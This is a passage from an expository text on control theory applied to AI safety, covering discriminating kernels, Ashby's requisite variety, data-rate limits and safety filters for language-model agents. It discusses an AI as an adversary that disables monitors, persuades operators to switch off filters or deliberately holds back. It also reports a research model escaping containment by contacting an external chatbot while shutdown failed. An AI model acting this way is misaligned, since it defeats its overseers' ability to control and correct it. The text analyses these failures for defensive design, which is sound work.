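A feedback rule makes a set *robustly invariant* if the state never leaves the set under that rule, however the disturbance varies within D. The discriminating kernel, introduced earlier as a protection against grid errors, is the largest part of the safe set that some rule makes robustly invariant. Nagumo's test still applies at the boundary, but now a suitable input must keep the velocity from pointing outward for every d in D. If the disturbance can add any velocity of size up to b, it can lower a barrier function h at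 an extra rate of up to b|∇h|, so a safety filter must allow for this.

### Strength against strength

The simplest case is a tug-of-war over one number:

x' = u + d, with |u| ≤ a and |d| ≤ b.

Let the safe set be the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 1, the worst disturbance pushes outward with strength b, and the controller can push back with strength at most a. If a ≥ b, the rule u = −ax keeps x in the safe set. At x = 1 it gives x' = −a + d, which is never positive, and at x = −1 it gives x' = a + d, which is never negative.

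If a < b, an opponent who always pushes to the right makes x rise at a rate of at least b − a, whatever the controller does, so the state leaves the interval within 2/(b − a) units of time. The discriminating kernel is therefore the whole interval when a ≥ b and empty when a < b. A longer interval only postpones the exit. With a = 1 and b = 1.01, a state that starts at the centre can take 100 units of time to reach the edge, and for most of that time the controller seems to be working.

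Whether a system can be kept safe depends on control authority, the strength of the input compared with that of the disturbance. The cart shows the same effect more gradually. If its motor has strength a and wind can push it with strength up to b, full braking against the worst wind slows it only at rate a − b, so its kernel is the same as that of a cart in still air with a motor of strength a − b. With a motor of strength 0.5, the kernel fills 83% of the box in still air, 67% when b = 0.25 and 42% when b = 0.4.

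### Who moves first

In the tug-of-war, the controller doesn't need to know d in advance, because a full push inward at the edge works against every disturbance. Other systems are less forgiving. Suppose time advances in steps,

next x = x + u + d,

with u and d both between −1 and 1, and the safe set runs from −½ to ½. A controller that sees d before it chooses u can pick u = −d, and x never changes. Every state in the interval is then safe forever. If the controller has to choose first, the opponent can afterwards shift the state by up to 1 in either direction. The possible next states span a length of 2 and the safe set has a length of only 1, so the controller can't guarantee safety for even one step from any starting point.

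The two cases differ only in the order of "for some input" and "for every disturbance". In the first, every disturbance has an input that works, but the input can depend on the disturbance. The second is a stronger condition because the same input must work for every disturbance. A goalkeeper can stop a shot to either side by diving that way, but cannot cover both sides with one dive.

In continuous time, it makes no difference whether the controller or the opponent chooses first if the input u and the disturbance d contribute separately to the velocity, as in x' = u + d. The controller's best input is then the same whatever the disturbance. The order matters when the input and the disturbance change each other's effect. If x' = −ud and each side can only pick −1 or 1, a controller that sees d can always make x fall, but an opponent who sees u can always make x rise.

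Viability theorists distinguish *discriminating domains* from *leadership domains*. A controller can keep the state in a discriminating domain if it can react to the current disturbance, and in a leadership domain even if it must choose its input before knowing the disturbance. *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (2019) connects both with *dominions*, the sets in which one player of a game can keep the state. The usual theory of discriminating domains needs convexity assumptions, such as a convex set of inputs.

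Engineers often use "discriminating kernel" for the stronger condition too. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines it, over a finite time, as the states from which some control keeps the system in the set for every disturbance. To be conservative, the paper lets one side use a *non-anticipative strategy*, which can respond to the other side's past and present choices but not to future ones. Giving this advantage to the opponent is the cautious choice when the opponent is an AI, so from here on "discriminating kernel" means the version in which the opponent has it.

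The same paper treats the state of one subsystem as a worst-case disturbance to another. The resulting discriminating kernel is an inner approximation of the true viability kernel. Treating a poorly understood influence in the same way makes the calculation conservative but safe, provided that D contains every value the influence can take.

### A faster guard who still loses

Continuous-time contests of this kind are called *differential games*. *Anytime computation algorithms for approach-evasion differential games* (2013) describes two main ways to compute solutions. One solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, the version of the earlier equation for V in which an opponent picks d. This method requires a continuous value function, which many games of interest don't have. The other approximates discriminating kernels and can handle jumps in the value.

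Few such games have exact solutions, but the lady in the lake does. A swimmer in a round lake of radius R tries to reach the shore before a guard who can't swim gets to her landing point. Suppose the guard runs four times as fast as she swims. When she is less than R/4 from the centre, she can circle it in less time than the guard needs to run round the lake, so she can get to the side opposite him. From there she has about 0.75R to swim. The guard has to run half the circumference, πR, and she could swim 0.785R in that time, so she lands first.

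The guard has to be about 4.6 times as fast as the swimmer to keep her in when she starts at the centre. He is only four times as fast, and she can swim back to the centre from anywhere in the lake, so his discriminating kernel is empty. Comparing a with b is enough to decide the tug-of-war, but in general the outcome also depends on the geometry and on which moves each side can make.

### The AI as controller or as disturbance

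Anyone who applies this theory to an AI system has to decide whether the AI chooses u or d.

If the AI computes the safe action, it is the controller. Being in the viability kernel guarantees only that a safe input exists, and the AI still has to find and use it. The proof therefore holds only if the AI cooperates. If it does, a more capable AI is an advantage, because it can find suitable inputs faster and may have stronger ones. But the proof doesn't guarantee safety if the AI has other aims, because it can then choose an input outside the regulation map.

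If the AI is the disturbance, people and the tools they trust choose u. They don't need the AI's cooperation, since the discriminating kernel already allows for the worst thing it could do. They need enough authority to counter the AI's actions. They also need enough different responses, a requirement the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And they have to know the AI's options, because the guarantee covers only what is in D. A more capable AI is a threat here if its capability adds options to D.

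A safety filter combines the two roles. The AI proposes actions and the filter decides which ones reach the machine. As long as every action passes through the filter, a hostile proposal is no more dangerous than a careless one. Any way of bypassing the filter, such as persuading an operator to switch it off, belongs in D.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the roboticist Fernández Fisac states such guarantees conditionally. The designer specifies a set of starting states, a set of possible disturbances and a failure set. If the environment stays within the specified disturbances, the system never enters the failure set from any of the starting states. He uses three collisions of automated cars to show what happens when people don't behave as a system assumes. A Google car turned into the path of a bus that did not stop, a driver who did not yield hit an Uber car, and a Tesla driver did not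 take over fast enough. In the terms used here, the first two are disturbances from outside D, and the third is a fallback that acted too late.

### Does a more capable opponent empty the kernel?

A sceptic can use the tug-of-war to argue that people cannot contain a sufficiently capable AI. Adding options to D never enlarges the discriminating kernel and may shrink it. A more capable AI finds more options, including unknown software flaws and persuasive arguments. It may also weaken the controller's inputs, for instance by disabling a monitor. Human authority grows slowly by comparison, so b eventually exceeds a.

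The sceptic can add that the change may come without warning. With a = 1, the controller can hold the whole interval when b is 0.99 and none of it when b is 1.01. A good record against the weaker opponent is little evidence that the controller can withstand the stronger one, especially if the opponent has deliberately held back so far.

People cannot list all of the AI's options by testing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

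The discriminating kernel is already defined for an opponent who always makes the best possible choice from D, so an opponent who is better at choosing among the same options can't shrink it further. A careful player never loses at noughts and crosses, even to a superintelligence, because the rules limit the moves. Whether the kernel is empty therefore depends on the limits on an AI's actions, not on its intelligence alone.

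The people who set those limits also don't have to list every action, but only to bound what the actions can do to the state. The condition |d| ≤ b covers infinitely many disturbances, including ones that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a program that can spend at most 100 dollars from an account can't lose more than that, whatever it buys.

This reply refutes the claim that intelligence by itself must empty the kernel. But a sceptic can still reasonably ask why anyone should believe the bound. A spending limit is only as reliable as the bank's software and staff, and a capable AI might find a way past both. So the state that people keep safe has to include whether the limit is working, and D has to include the ways to attack it. Tests that find no way past a limit are weaker evidence than an argument for why none exists. Whether such an argument is available depends on the particular system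 and can't be determined from the kernel's definition.

### Time to notice and time to act

The tug-of-war also assumes that the controller reacts at once. Suppose instead that people need a time T₁ to detect a problem and a further time T₂ to stop it. If the state is a distance m from the failure set and can approach it at a rate of at most r, they are sure to be in time if

T₁ + T₂ < m/r.

Detection time plus reaction time must be shorter than the time the state takes to leave the safe region. Suppose the state drifts at 0.01 units per second, and it takes 65 seconds to detect the drift and another 35 to halt it. The state moves 1 unit in those 100 seconds, so it must be more than 1 unit from the boundary when the drift begins.

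A stronger input can't compensate for the delay. Suppose the controller of x' = u + d receives each measurement of the state after a delay T. It can account for its own inputs during that time but not for the disturbance, which could have moved the state by up to bT in either direction. The possible states therefore span 2bT, so the safe interval must be at least that long, however large the input bound a is. With b = 0.01 and T = 100, an interval from −1 to 1 is only just long enough.

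A system may need space as well as time to stop. The cart in the safety-filter example, moving at speed 0.5, could begin full braking as late as x = 0.75. If its computer takes one unit of time to react, the cart coasts another 0.5 before braking begins, so the decision to brake has to come by x = 0.25.

Exponential growth is harder to handle than steady drift. If a quantity doubles every 10 seconds, it grows by a factor of 1,024 during a 100-second delay. People can stop it in time only if it starts below about a thousandth of the permitted level, and every further 10 seconds of delay halves that threshold.

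The 35 seconds in the drift example comes from OpenAI's central system for tracking and stopping model workloads across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That doesn't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do about it, which can be much longer. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that alerts at OpenAI went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. A drift of 0.01 units a second covers 18 units in 30 minutes, and the 35 seconds adds only about a third of a unit. OpenAI said it aimed to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

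The delay also depends on whether every part of the chain works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a research model in a restricted environment contacted an external chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The same drift would cover about 100 units in that time. A margin based on the first 18 minutes would have been about a tenth of what was needed.

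OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when something else fails. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output stops. The safe input is therefore the default, and a breakdown causes an unnecessary stop instead of a longer delay.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A controller has some warning when a state drifts, but an agent that publishes a password goes from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one in a single act. The time to escape is then practically zero, so no reaction is fast enough.

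Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse this case for large groups of AI agents that share one underlying model. The two Federal Reserve researchers compare three kinds of safeguard. Review catches harmful actions that are in progress or reversible, reversibility lets people undo the damage, and prevention removes an agent's ability to do the harmful thing at all. Harm arrives in sudden jumps, some of which hit many agents at once. For irreversible harm, the average loss per agent in the worst cases levels off, as the group grows, at

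gθ(1 − c)Λ/(1 − τ) + μ.

Here Λ is the rate of shared shocks, θ is their size, g is the share of agents exposed to them, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. τ sets which cases count as the worst (0.95 means the worst 5%), and μ is the average loss from irreversible events that affect agents separately. The strength of review and the degree of reversibility don't appear in the formula. Complete prevention removes the first term, and limiting how many agents share the exposure reduces it.

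Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the probability of eventually leaving the safe region is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervening at run time, and depends only on the rate at which irreversible events occur. If that rate is a constant λ, for example, the chance of avoiding them for a time t is e^(−λt), which falls towards zero as t grows.

Both conclusions depend on assumptions about what an intervention can affect. The formula assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. The result about time assumes "commit-exogeneity", meaning that the run-time controller cannot influence when an agent commits such an act. Given this assumption, it is unsurprising that run-time control makes no difference. Simulations agree with the formula to within half a percent, but they use illustrative numbers and test the mathematics, not the assumptions.

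The assumptions fit a monitor that reads a log and stops the agent afterwards, but not a safety filter that holds every payment until it passes a check, because the filter acts before the money moves. So the result is a strong reason not to rely on detection and shutdown against irreversible acts, but it doesn't rule out control before an act takes effect. Prevention works in the model because it removes options from D, as explained in the reply to the sceptic.

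### Small risks over many steps

Some disturbances have no firm bound, only a low probability of being large. Suppose a system fails with probability one in a million at each step, whatever has happened before. The chance that it survives a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. At one step per second, a million steps take less than twelve days. Over ten million steps, the chance of failure is about 99.995%, and over an unlimited number it is 1.

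For a system to stay safe indefinitely with positive probability, its risk of failure must fall fast enough over time. Let pₖ be the probability of failure at step k, given no earlier failure. The probability of never failing is the product of all the factors 1 − pₖ. When the risks are small, this product is close to e raised to minus their sum. The product is positive exactly when every pₖ is less than 1 and the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

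| Risk at step k | Sum of the risks | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million at every step | infinite | 0 |
| one in a million, divided by k | infinite | 0 |
| one in a million, halved after every million steps | 2 | 14% |
| one in a million, divided by k² | 0.0000016 | 99.9998% |

The second row shows that a risk can shrink to zero and still make failure certain eventually. In that row, though, the chance of failure reaches one half only after a number of steps that is about 300,000 digits long.

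The risks don't have to be independent, because each pₖ already takes the past into account. Suppose a design has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes a failure at some point in its first year, and otherwise never fails. There is some risk throughout that year, but the design has a 99% chance of never failing. A non-zero risk today therefore doesn't prove that failure is inevitable. To prove that, one must also show that the later risks add up to infinity.

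The opposite is just as hard to establish from experience. A million steps without a failure are only just enough to exclude a constant risk of three in a million per step at the usual 95% confidence level. At that risk, the chance of a failure in the next million steps would be 95%. The risk may also rise. OpenAI noted of its long-running model that persistence gives a system more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A more capable successor may also have a different risk per step.

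For ordinary noise, a wider margin can greatly lower the risk. Suppose a controller brings x back to zero at every step, then a random error with a bell-curve distribution moves it, and the safe set again runs from −1 to 1. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.2, the risk per step is about 0.6 in a million, and the chance of failure over a million steps is 44%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, failure is still certain eventually, but at one step per second the average wait is about two thousand trillion years. These probabilities don't apply to an opponent who looks for the worst possible error, so the controller then needs a bound on d.

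## How much information and how many responses are needed

A bound on the disturbance determines how strong a controller's inputs have to be. The controller also needs enough different inputs, and enough information to pick the right one. Cyberneticists and control theorists have proved minimum requirements for both, and these are much lower when the controller only has to keep the state in a region than when it has to produce an exact outcome.

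### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby approached the subject from biology, asking what it means for a mouse to survive an encounter with a cat. The mouse may end up in any posture, at various temperatures, and with one ear or two. It has survived if its state is still among those we agree to call "living mouse". An organism stays among such states by keeping its *essential variables*, such as blood volume, within limits. Ashby pointed out that survival in this sense is the same as the stability of a set, which is also called forward invariance.

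He described regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. In one of his tables, with five disturbances and four responses, the regulator can always force outcome a, can't always force b, and can never force c. If a is acceptable, the regulator can keep the outcome acceptable for ever without having full control over it.

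The *law of requisite variety* sets a minimum on how many different outcomes occur. It assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With c responses, the regulator can then produce the same outcome for at most c disturbances, so r disturbances lead to at least r/c different outcomes.

Suppose there are 64 disturbances and 8 responses. Then at least 64/8 = 8 distinct outcomes occur, whatever the regulator does. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator fails against at least 56 of the disturbances. If eight outcomes are acceptable, the law doesn't rule out success. A regulator with m acceptable outcomes needs at least 64/m responses, so it needs at least 64 to hold a single outcome and at least two to stay within a region of 32 outcomes.

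*Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control, alongside the ability to set goals, a working control loop and sufficiently aligned goals among the parts of the system. It allows a goal to be a set of world states, and the larger that set is, the fewer responses the controller needs by Ashby's count.

Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success. In one example, the disturbances d are numbered from 0 to 63, the responses r are numbered from 0 to 7, and outcomes 0 to 7 are acceptable. If the outcome is d − 8r, the regulator always succeeds by choosing r to be d/8 rounded down. If the outcome is d − r, different disturbances still give different outcomes under any one response, and the count is the same, but no response brings disturbance 63 below 56. The regulator then has enough responses, but they are too weak, so it lacks control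 authority.

The minimum can also be lower than r/c, because outcomes often repeat within a column in real tables. Ashby showed that if each outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc). For example, a tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same negligible effect, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate response to each. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each attack differently.

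### One bit per step

Ashby concluded that a regulator can't counter more variety than it can transmit from the disturbance to its response. Control theorists later worked out how fast the information has to flow. Kawan and Da Silva (2017) explain in *Invariance entropy for a class of partially hyperbolic sets* that the *invariance entropy* of a set measures the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep the state in the set, if it learns about the state only through a noiseless digital channel.

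Nair, Evans, Mareels and Moran introduced a measure of this kind for discrete time, and Colonius and Kawan introduced one for continuous time. Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, note that the two are equivalent once adapted to the same discrete-time setting. Let r(T) be the smallest number of input sequences of length T such that, from every state in the set, at least one keeps the state in the set for all T steps. Picking one of these sequences takes log₂ r(T) bits, and the invariance entropy is the limit of log₂ r(T)/T as T grows.

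Take the doubling system again,

next x = 2x + u,

with u between −1 and 1 and the safe set from −1 to 1. If x is positive or zero, the controller applies u = −1. Doubling x gives a number between 0 and 2, and subtracting 1 brings it back between −1 and 1. If x is negative, u = 1 works in the same way. The controller therefore needs only the sign of x, which is one bit per step.

A rate below one bit per step is not enough. The distance between two states that receive the same inputs doubles at each step. If both are still in the safe set after T steps, they are at most 2 apart, so they started at most 2/2ᵀ apart. Each input sequence therefore works only for starting states within an interval of that length. Covering the whole safe set takes at least 2ᵀ sequences, and choosing among them takes at least T bits over T steps.

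The controller in this example never has much information about the current state. The signs act as binary digits of the starting point, so after a million steps the controller could calculate where the state began to about 300,000 decimal places. But every step doubles the remaining uncertainty, so the controller can still determine only which half of the interval the state is in now, which is all the information it needs.

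Now add a second variable that no input affects:

next y = y/2.

Let the safe set be the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Like the decaying variable in the earlier box example, y makes the system uncontrollable but stays within its limits by itself. The controller therefore still needs only the sign of x, which takes one bit per step. Adding a thousand more variables like y would not raise the required data rate. If y doubled at each step instead, no data rate would be high enough, because the controller has no input that affects y and so could not use information about it.

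For linear systems, Kawan and Delvenne give the minimum number of bits per step as the sum of log₂|λ| over the eigenvalues λ with |λ| > 1, which are the growth factors of the unstable motions. In this example the eigenvalues are 2 and ½, so only the 2 counts. A variable that grows by 10% per step needs about 0.14 bits per step, or roughly one bit every seven steps.

This result, a form of the *data-rate theorem*, has several conditions:

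- The set is closed and bounded, has an interior, and contains a smaller closed set in its interior into which some input can take the state from anywhere in the set in one step.
- The channel transmits without delay, and its capacity counts only what it can transmit without error.
- The sender knows the state exactly.
- There are no disturbances.

The doubling system narrowly fails the condition on inputs, because from x = 1 the best input leaves the state on the edge of the set, but a direct count gives the same answer as the formula. For a single system, the formula doesn't assume controllability. The rate also doesn't depend on the size or shape of the set.

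The required information rate is harder to calculate for nonlinear systems. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) cites closed formulas based on average growth rates, but these assume controllability and uniform hyperbolicity (a clean division into directions that shrink and directions that grow). Controllability helps in calculating the rate, but the definition of invariance entropy doesn't require it.

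### Why the size of the region matters

Once there are disturbances, the size of the region does affect the data rate. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, give the example

next x = x/2 + u + d,

with u between −1 and 1, d between −3 and 3, and the safe set from −4 to 4. Without the disturbance, x would shrink on its own and the controller would need no information at all. With it, the controller needs one bit per step. At x = 4, the worst disturbance leads to 5 + u, so u has to be −1, while at x = −4 it has to be 1. The sign of x is again sufficient.

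The requirement comes from a shortage of room. The disturbance spreads every state over a length of 6, and the safe set has a length of 8. States that share an input may therefore spread over at most 2 after the halving, or 4 before it, so the controller has to divide the safe set into at least two groups. For one variable with growth factor a, a safe set of length q and disturbances that span a length w, Rungger and Zamani's lower bound is

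log₂(|a|q/(q − w)) bits per step.

The table applies this to wider and narrower safe sets for the same system, and adds the input strength needed for the worst case at the edge.

| Safe set | Lower bound on bits per step | Input strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| −3.1 to 3.1 | 3.95 | 1.45 |
| −3.5 to 3.5 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| −4 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| −6 to 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the widest set, the state stays inside even if the controller does nothing, because x/2 and the disturbance are each at most 3 in size. As the set shrinks towards the range of the disturbance, the information required grows without limit. Limits on information therefore apply to safety as well as to full control, but they become less demanding as the region grows and the instability weakens.

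At the opposite extreme, a region with no thickness can require information even when the system has no instability. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (Yao, 2026) describes a system of three variables, none of which grows, yet keeping the state exactly in the region takes one bit per unit of time. One variable stores an endless string of binary digits, and the region is so thin that the input has to follow those digits exactly. But the effect of the input fades as e⁻ᵗ, so late mistakes hardly move the state. If the state may stray from the region by any fixed distance, however small, the long-run data rate is zero. For a distance of 0.001, a fixed list of 128 input schedules is enough forever.

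### Information and entropy

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd expressed a similar trade-off in terms of probability. The *entropy* H of the state measures in bits how uncertain it is. If the state is equally likely to have any of n values, H = log₂ n. Their bound is

reduction in H ≤ largest reduction possible without measurement + I,

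where I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the controller's measurement provides about the state.

Suppose the state is equally likely to have any of 64 values, so its entropy H is 6 bits, and each input only rearranges these values. Without a measurement, no input reduces the entropy. If a measurement gives 3 bits of information about the state, the controller can lower H to 3 bits at best, or eight equally likely outcomes, as in Ashby's count. But an input that sends every state to the same resting point removes all 6 bits without any measurement, much as the tortoise's shell does.

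The bound also explains the data rate of the doubling system. Each step doubles the length over which the state is spread, which adds one bit of entropy, so the controller must obtain at least one bit per step to offset it.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee safety, since a system known to be in a particular failure state has zero entropy. A system can also be safe while its exact state is uncertain. If the safe set has eight states, H can be as high as 3 bits without any danger. The bound gives the amount of information a controller needs to reduce uncertainty by a given amount, but it doesn't show whether the controller uses that information well.

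### What a regulator has to model

Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* in 1970. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* connects it to current research on complex systems. People often take Conant and Ashby's title to mean that nobody can regulate a system without a full internal copy of it. If that were true, it would undermine the hope of keeping a system safe without understanding all of it.

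Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than this. They used a game like Ashby's earlier one, in which the system produces a state s, the regulator responds with r, and s and r together determine the outcome. They called a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, and they proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same s. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and they called this function a model.

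A regulator that responds identically to every state also follows such a function, and so does the rule for the doubling system, which maps infinitely many values of x to two inputs. Neither could be used to predict what the system will do next. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has access to s, so it doesn't show that a regulator must work out hidden states from partial observations. It rates regulators only by how low the entropy of their outcomes is, so a thermostat that always lets the pipes freeze would get the best possible rating.

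John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) derives a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. His regulator observes the system and must store a summary of its observations before it learns which of many games it has to play. If the games are varied enough, the best summary has to preserve the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the observations. Such a summary is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

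Keeping the system in one fixed safe set is a single task, so the regulator's summary can leave out a great deal. It must distinguish states that need different inputs, so it has to include any information that predicts an exit early enough to prevent it. A cart at x = 0.75, for example, may be standing still or may need full braking at once, so the regulator needs to know its speed as well as its position, but not its colour or the route it took. If people might change the safe set later, the summary must also include whatever information the new set will require.

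### What a controller has to observe

Engineers call a system *observable* if its outputs over time determine its state. Safety doesn't require observability. A controller can keep the state in a region if, whatever it has observed, a single input works for all the states consistent with those observations. In the example with x and y, the controller learns nothing about y from the sign of x, yet it keeps both variables within their limits.

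A hidden variable is more troublesome if it affects one that the controller has to regulate. Suppose an unseen influence can shift x by up to ½ at each step:

next x = 2x + u + d, with |d| ≤ ½.

To keep x between −1 and 1, the controller now has to distinguish four quarters of the interval instead of two halves, so it needs two bits per step and inputs of strength 1.5. It still doesn't have to observe d, but it has to know a bound on d, and it needs more precise measurements of x and stronger inputs to compensate for not knowing d's exact value. If d could shift x by 1 or more, no finite data rate would be enough.

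Ashby's example of poor observation is a railway signalman in fog, who knows it is foggy but often doesn't know where the trains are. The signalman can still prevent most collisions by setting every signal to stop, because that response works for almost all the positions the trains might be in, although it means abandoning the timetable.

Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026), in *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, tested how little information a controller needs on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers and 12 state variables. Their program learns to sort the states into groups and assigns each group one control signal lasting 0.02 seconds. They started 100,000 simulated ten-second flights in an ellipsoid around the drone's resting point. Nearly all the flights stayed in the ellipsoid with 14 signals, but under 10% did with fewer. Choosing among 14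 signals fifty times a second takes about 190 bits per second.

A controller with 26 signals did as well as one that divided the range of every variable in two, which produced 4,096 cells. Fourteen may not be the minimum, because a better choice of groups or signals might need fewer. The simulations also simplified the drone's equations, although this made very little difference over a single control signal.

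Yuceel and colleagues then gave the 26-signal controller only camera images of a marker. About 99% of the flights stayed in the region with images as small as 65 by 65 pixels, but only 58% did at 40 by 40. Training a controller can also require more information than running it. In principle, the vision network only has to identify the right group, but they also had to train it to estimate the full state, because a network trained on the groups alone couldn't distinguish a near miss from a gross error.

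Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, apply Ashby's law more strictly, requiring the gate that supervises an AI system to distinguish enough classes of behaviour to cover the full diversity of the system's behaviour. They measure this diversity as log₂(1 + MS) bits, where M is the size of the system's task space and S is its capability on a scale from 0 to 1. For a task space of a million and full capability, this is about 20 bits. Doubling the task space adds only one more bit, and the upper limit depends on the system's scope, not its capability.

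Confinement requires even less than this. A gate doesn't need a separate response to every behaviour if blocking an action always leads to an acceptable state. In Ashby's table, blocking is then a column whose entries are all the same harmless outcome. The gate has to send only one bit per proposed action, to allow or block it.

But working out that bit may take far more information than sending it. The data-rate theorem assumes that the sender knows the state exactly, and it doesn't count the measurement and computation needed to find it. To decide whether a long program is safe to run, a gate may have to examine every line. A gate that blocks everything needs no information, but it stops the system from doing anything useful.

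## Applications to language models and AI agents

A gate that allows or blocks an AI system's actions must identify which actions lead out of the safe set. To build one, someone must first define the state, the inputs, how the state changes and which states are acceptable. These choices are obvious for a cart, but researchers have made them in several ways for language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A guarantee that holds under one set of choices can be useless under another.

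### Activations, text or outcomes

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *hidden activations*. Researchers can treat the activations at one layer as the state and small changes to them as the control input. A classifier trained on labelled examples usually defines the safe set, which is the region it marks as safe. A program can read and adjust the activations before any harmful text appears.

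The activations for one token aren't a state in Kalman's sense, because what the model writes next also depends on results it has stored from all the earlier tokens. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, note that the exact state would include all these stored results. Since these accumulate with every token, they use the latest token's activations at one layer as an approximation.

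For a language model without tools, the text so far is a true state, since it determines the probability of every possible next token. The input is a filter's choice of which tokens to allow. This system is uncontrollable, because text only gets longer and can never return to an earlier state. It is still easy to keep safe if stopping is always acceptable and the filter can recognise objectionable text, because the filter can end the text just before it becomes objectionable.

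A drawback of treating each text as a state is the number of states. Llama 3 models choose from 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. The consequences of a text also depend on facts that the text may not include. The command "buy now" may be harmless when the account holds 1,000 dollars and harmful when it holds 10.

Researchers can instead define the state by outcomes, such as a bank balance or a car's distance from an obstacle. People can then describe the acceptable region with a number they understand. However, the controller needs a model of how the agent's actions change the world, and an agent that reads only text has access only to descriptions of the world.

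### What a learned boundary certifies

A proof of invariance shows only that the system stays within a given set. If that set consists of texts that a classifier scores as inoffensive, it includes any offensive texts that the classifier misses. Karnik and Bansal define failure with a classifier for offensive language that other researchers trained on about 58 million tweets. This classifier may score a politely worded plan for defrauding a pensioner as inoffensive, so a controller could keep every text in the set and still produce such plans. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments leave out other harms, including misinformation and encouragement of self-harm.

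A classifier's labelling errors matter more when a program searches for text that the classifier will pass. Suppose that 95 of 100 possible continuations of a prompt are harmful, and that the classifier passes all five harmless ones and 5% of the harmful ones, or about five. The classifier labels about 95% of the continuations correctly, but if the program picks at random among those that pass, about half of what reaches the user is harmful.

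More accurate labels reduce this problem, but extending the proof from labels to harm would still require showing that every state inside the learned boundary is acceptable in the sense people care about.

### The human–AI safety game

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed the framework behind much of this work. It defines safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. These needs are constraints that must hold at all times, while the person's other values belong in the AI's objective, where the AI can trade them off against one another.

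In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot only tells the child to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave a few messages later. As with the braking cart, the last chance to prevent this comes before anything looks wrong, when the chatbot can still specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac describe a conversation between an AI and a person as a game in which the AI is the controller and the person is the disturbance. The game's full state consists of the state of the world, the AI's internal state, and the person's beliefs and intentions. The AI can't observe all of this, so it keeps a set of actions the person might conceivably take next, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst of them at every step. The AI's safe states are those from which it can avoid failure whatever the opponent picks, so they form a discriminating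 kernel.

The designers choose which human actions the set includes. If it includes everything a person could do, the AI has to be so cautious that it is of little use. If the designers exclude reckless acts, such as knowingly microwaving metal, the guarantee no longer covers people who commit them.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem concerns a safety filter whose monitor checks whether a fallback policy could still keep the interaction safe. If the first state passes this check, the filtered interaction never enters the failure set, whatever policy the AI follows in its ordinary work and however the human behaves within the stated bounds. This guarantee requires the monitor to predict correctly what the fallback can do. It also covers only the *inferred* failure set, meaning the internal states in which the AI judges that something may have gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot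 may make a racist remark without detecting how it affects the user. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it lies outside the inferred failure set.

### Who draws the region for a general-purpose system?

A shopping agent can have a budget, but a general-purpose assistant has no single number that must stay above zero. Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to specify its failure set:

- Designers can write down rules that apply to everyone.
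- The AI can infer common-sense needs, such as not being electrocuted, from what it learned in training.
- A user can state a personal need, such as avoiding food that causes a severe allergic reaction.
- The AI can infer a personal need from behaviour, for instance that a topic distresses a particular user.

Written rules are the easiest to check, but nobody can write enough of them to cover every conversation. Inference covers more cases, but it makes the boundary a learned label again. Bajcsy and Fisac support the common-sense option with a few examples in which GPT-4 recognised a kitchen hazard, and they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

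The safe region also differs from user to user because their needs differ, and when people's needs conflict, somebody has to decide which gives way. For a general-purpose system, it is probably more realistic to specify many partial regions, such as limits on spending, file access and medical advice, than one region that excludes all harm.

### Recovering instead of refusing

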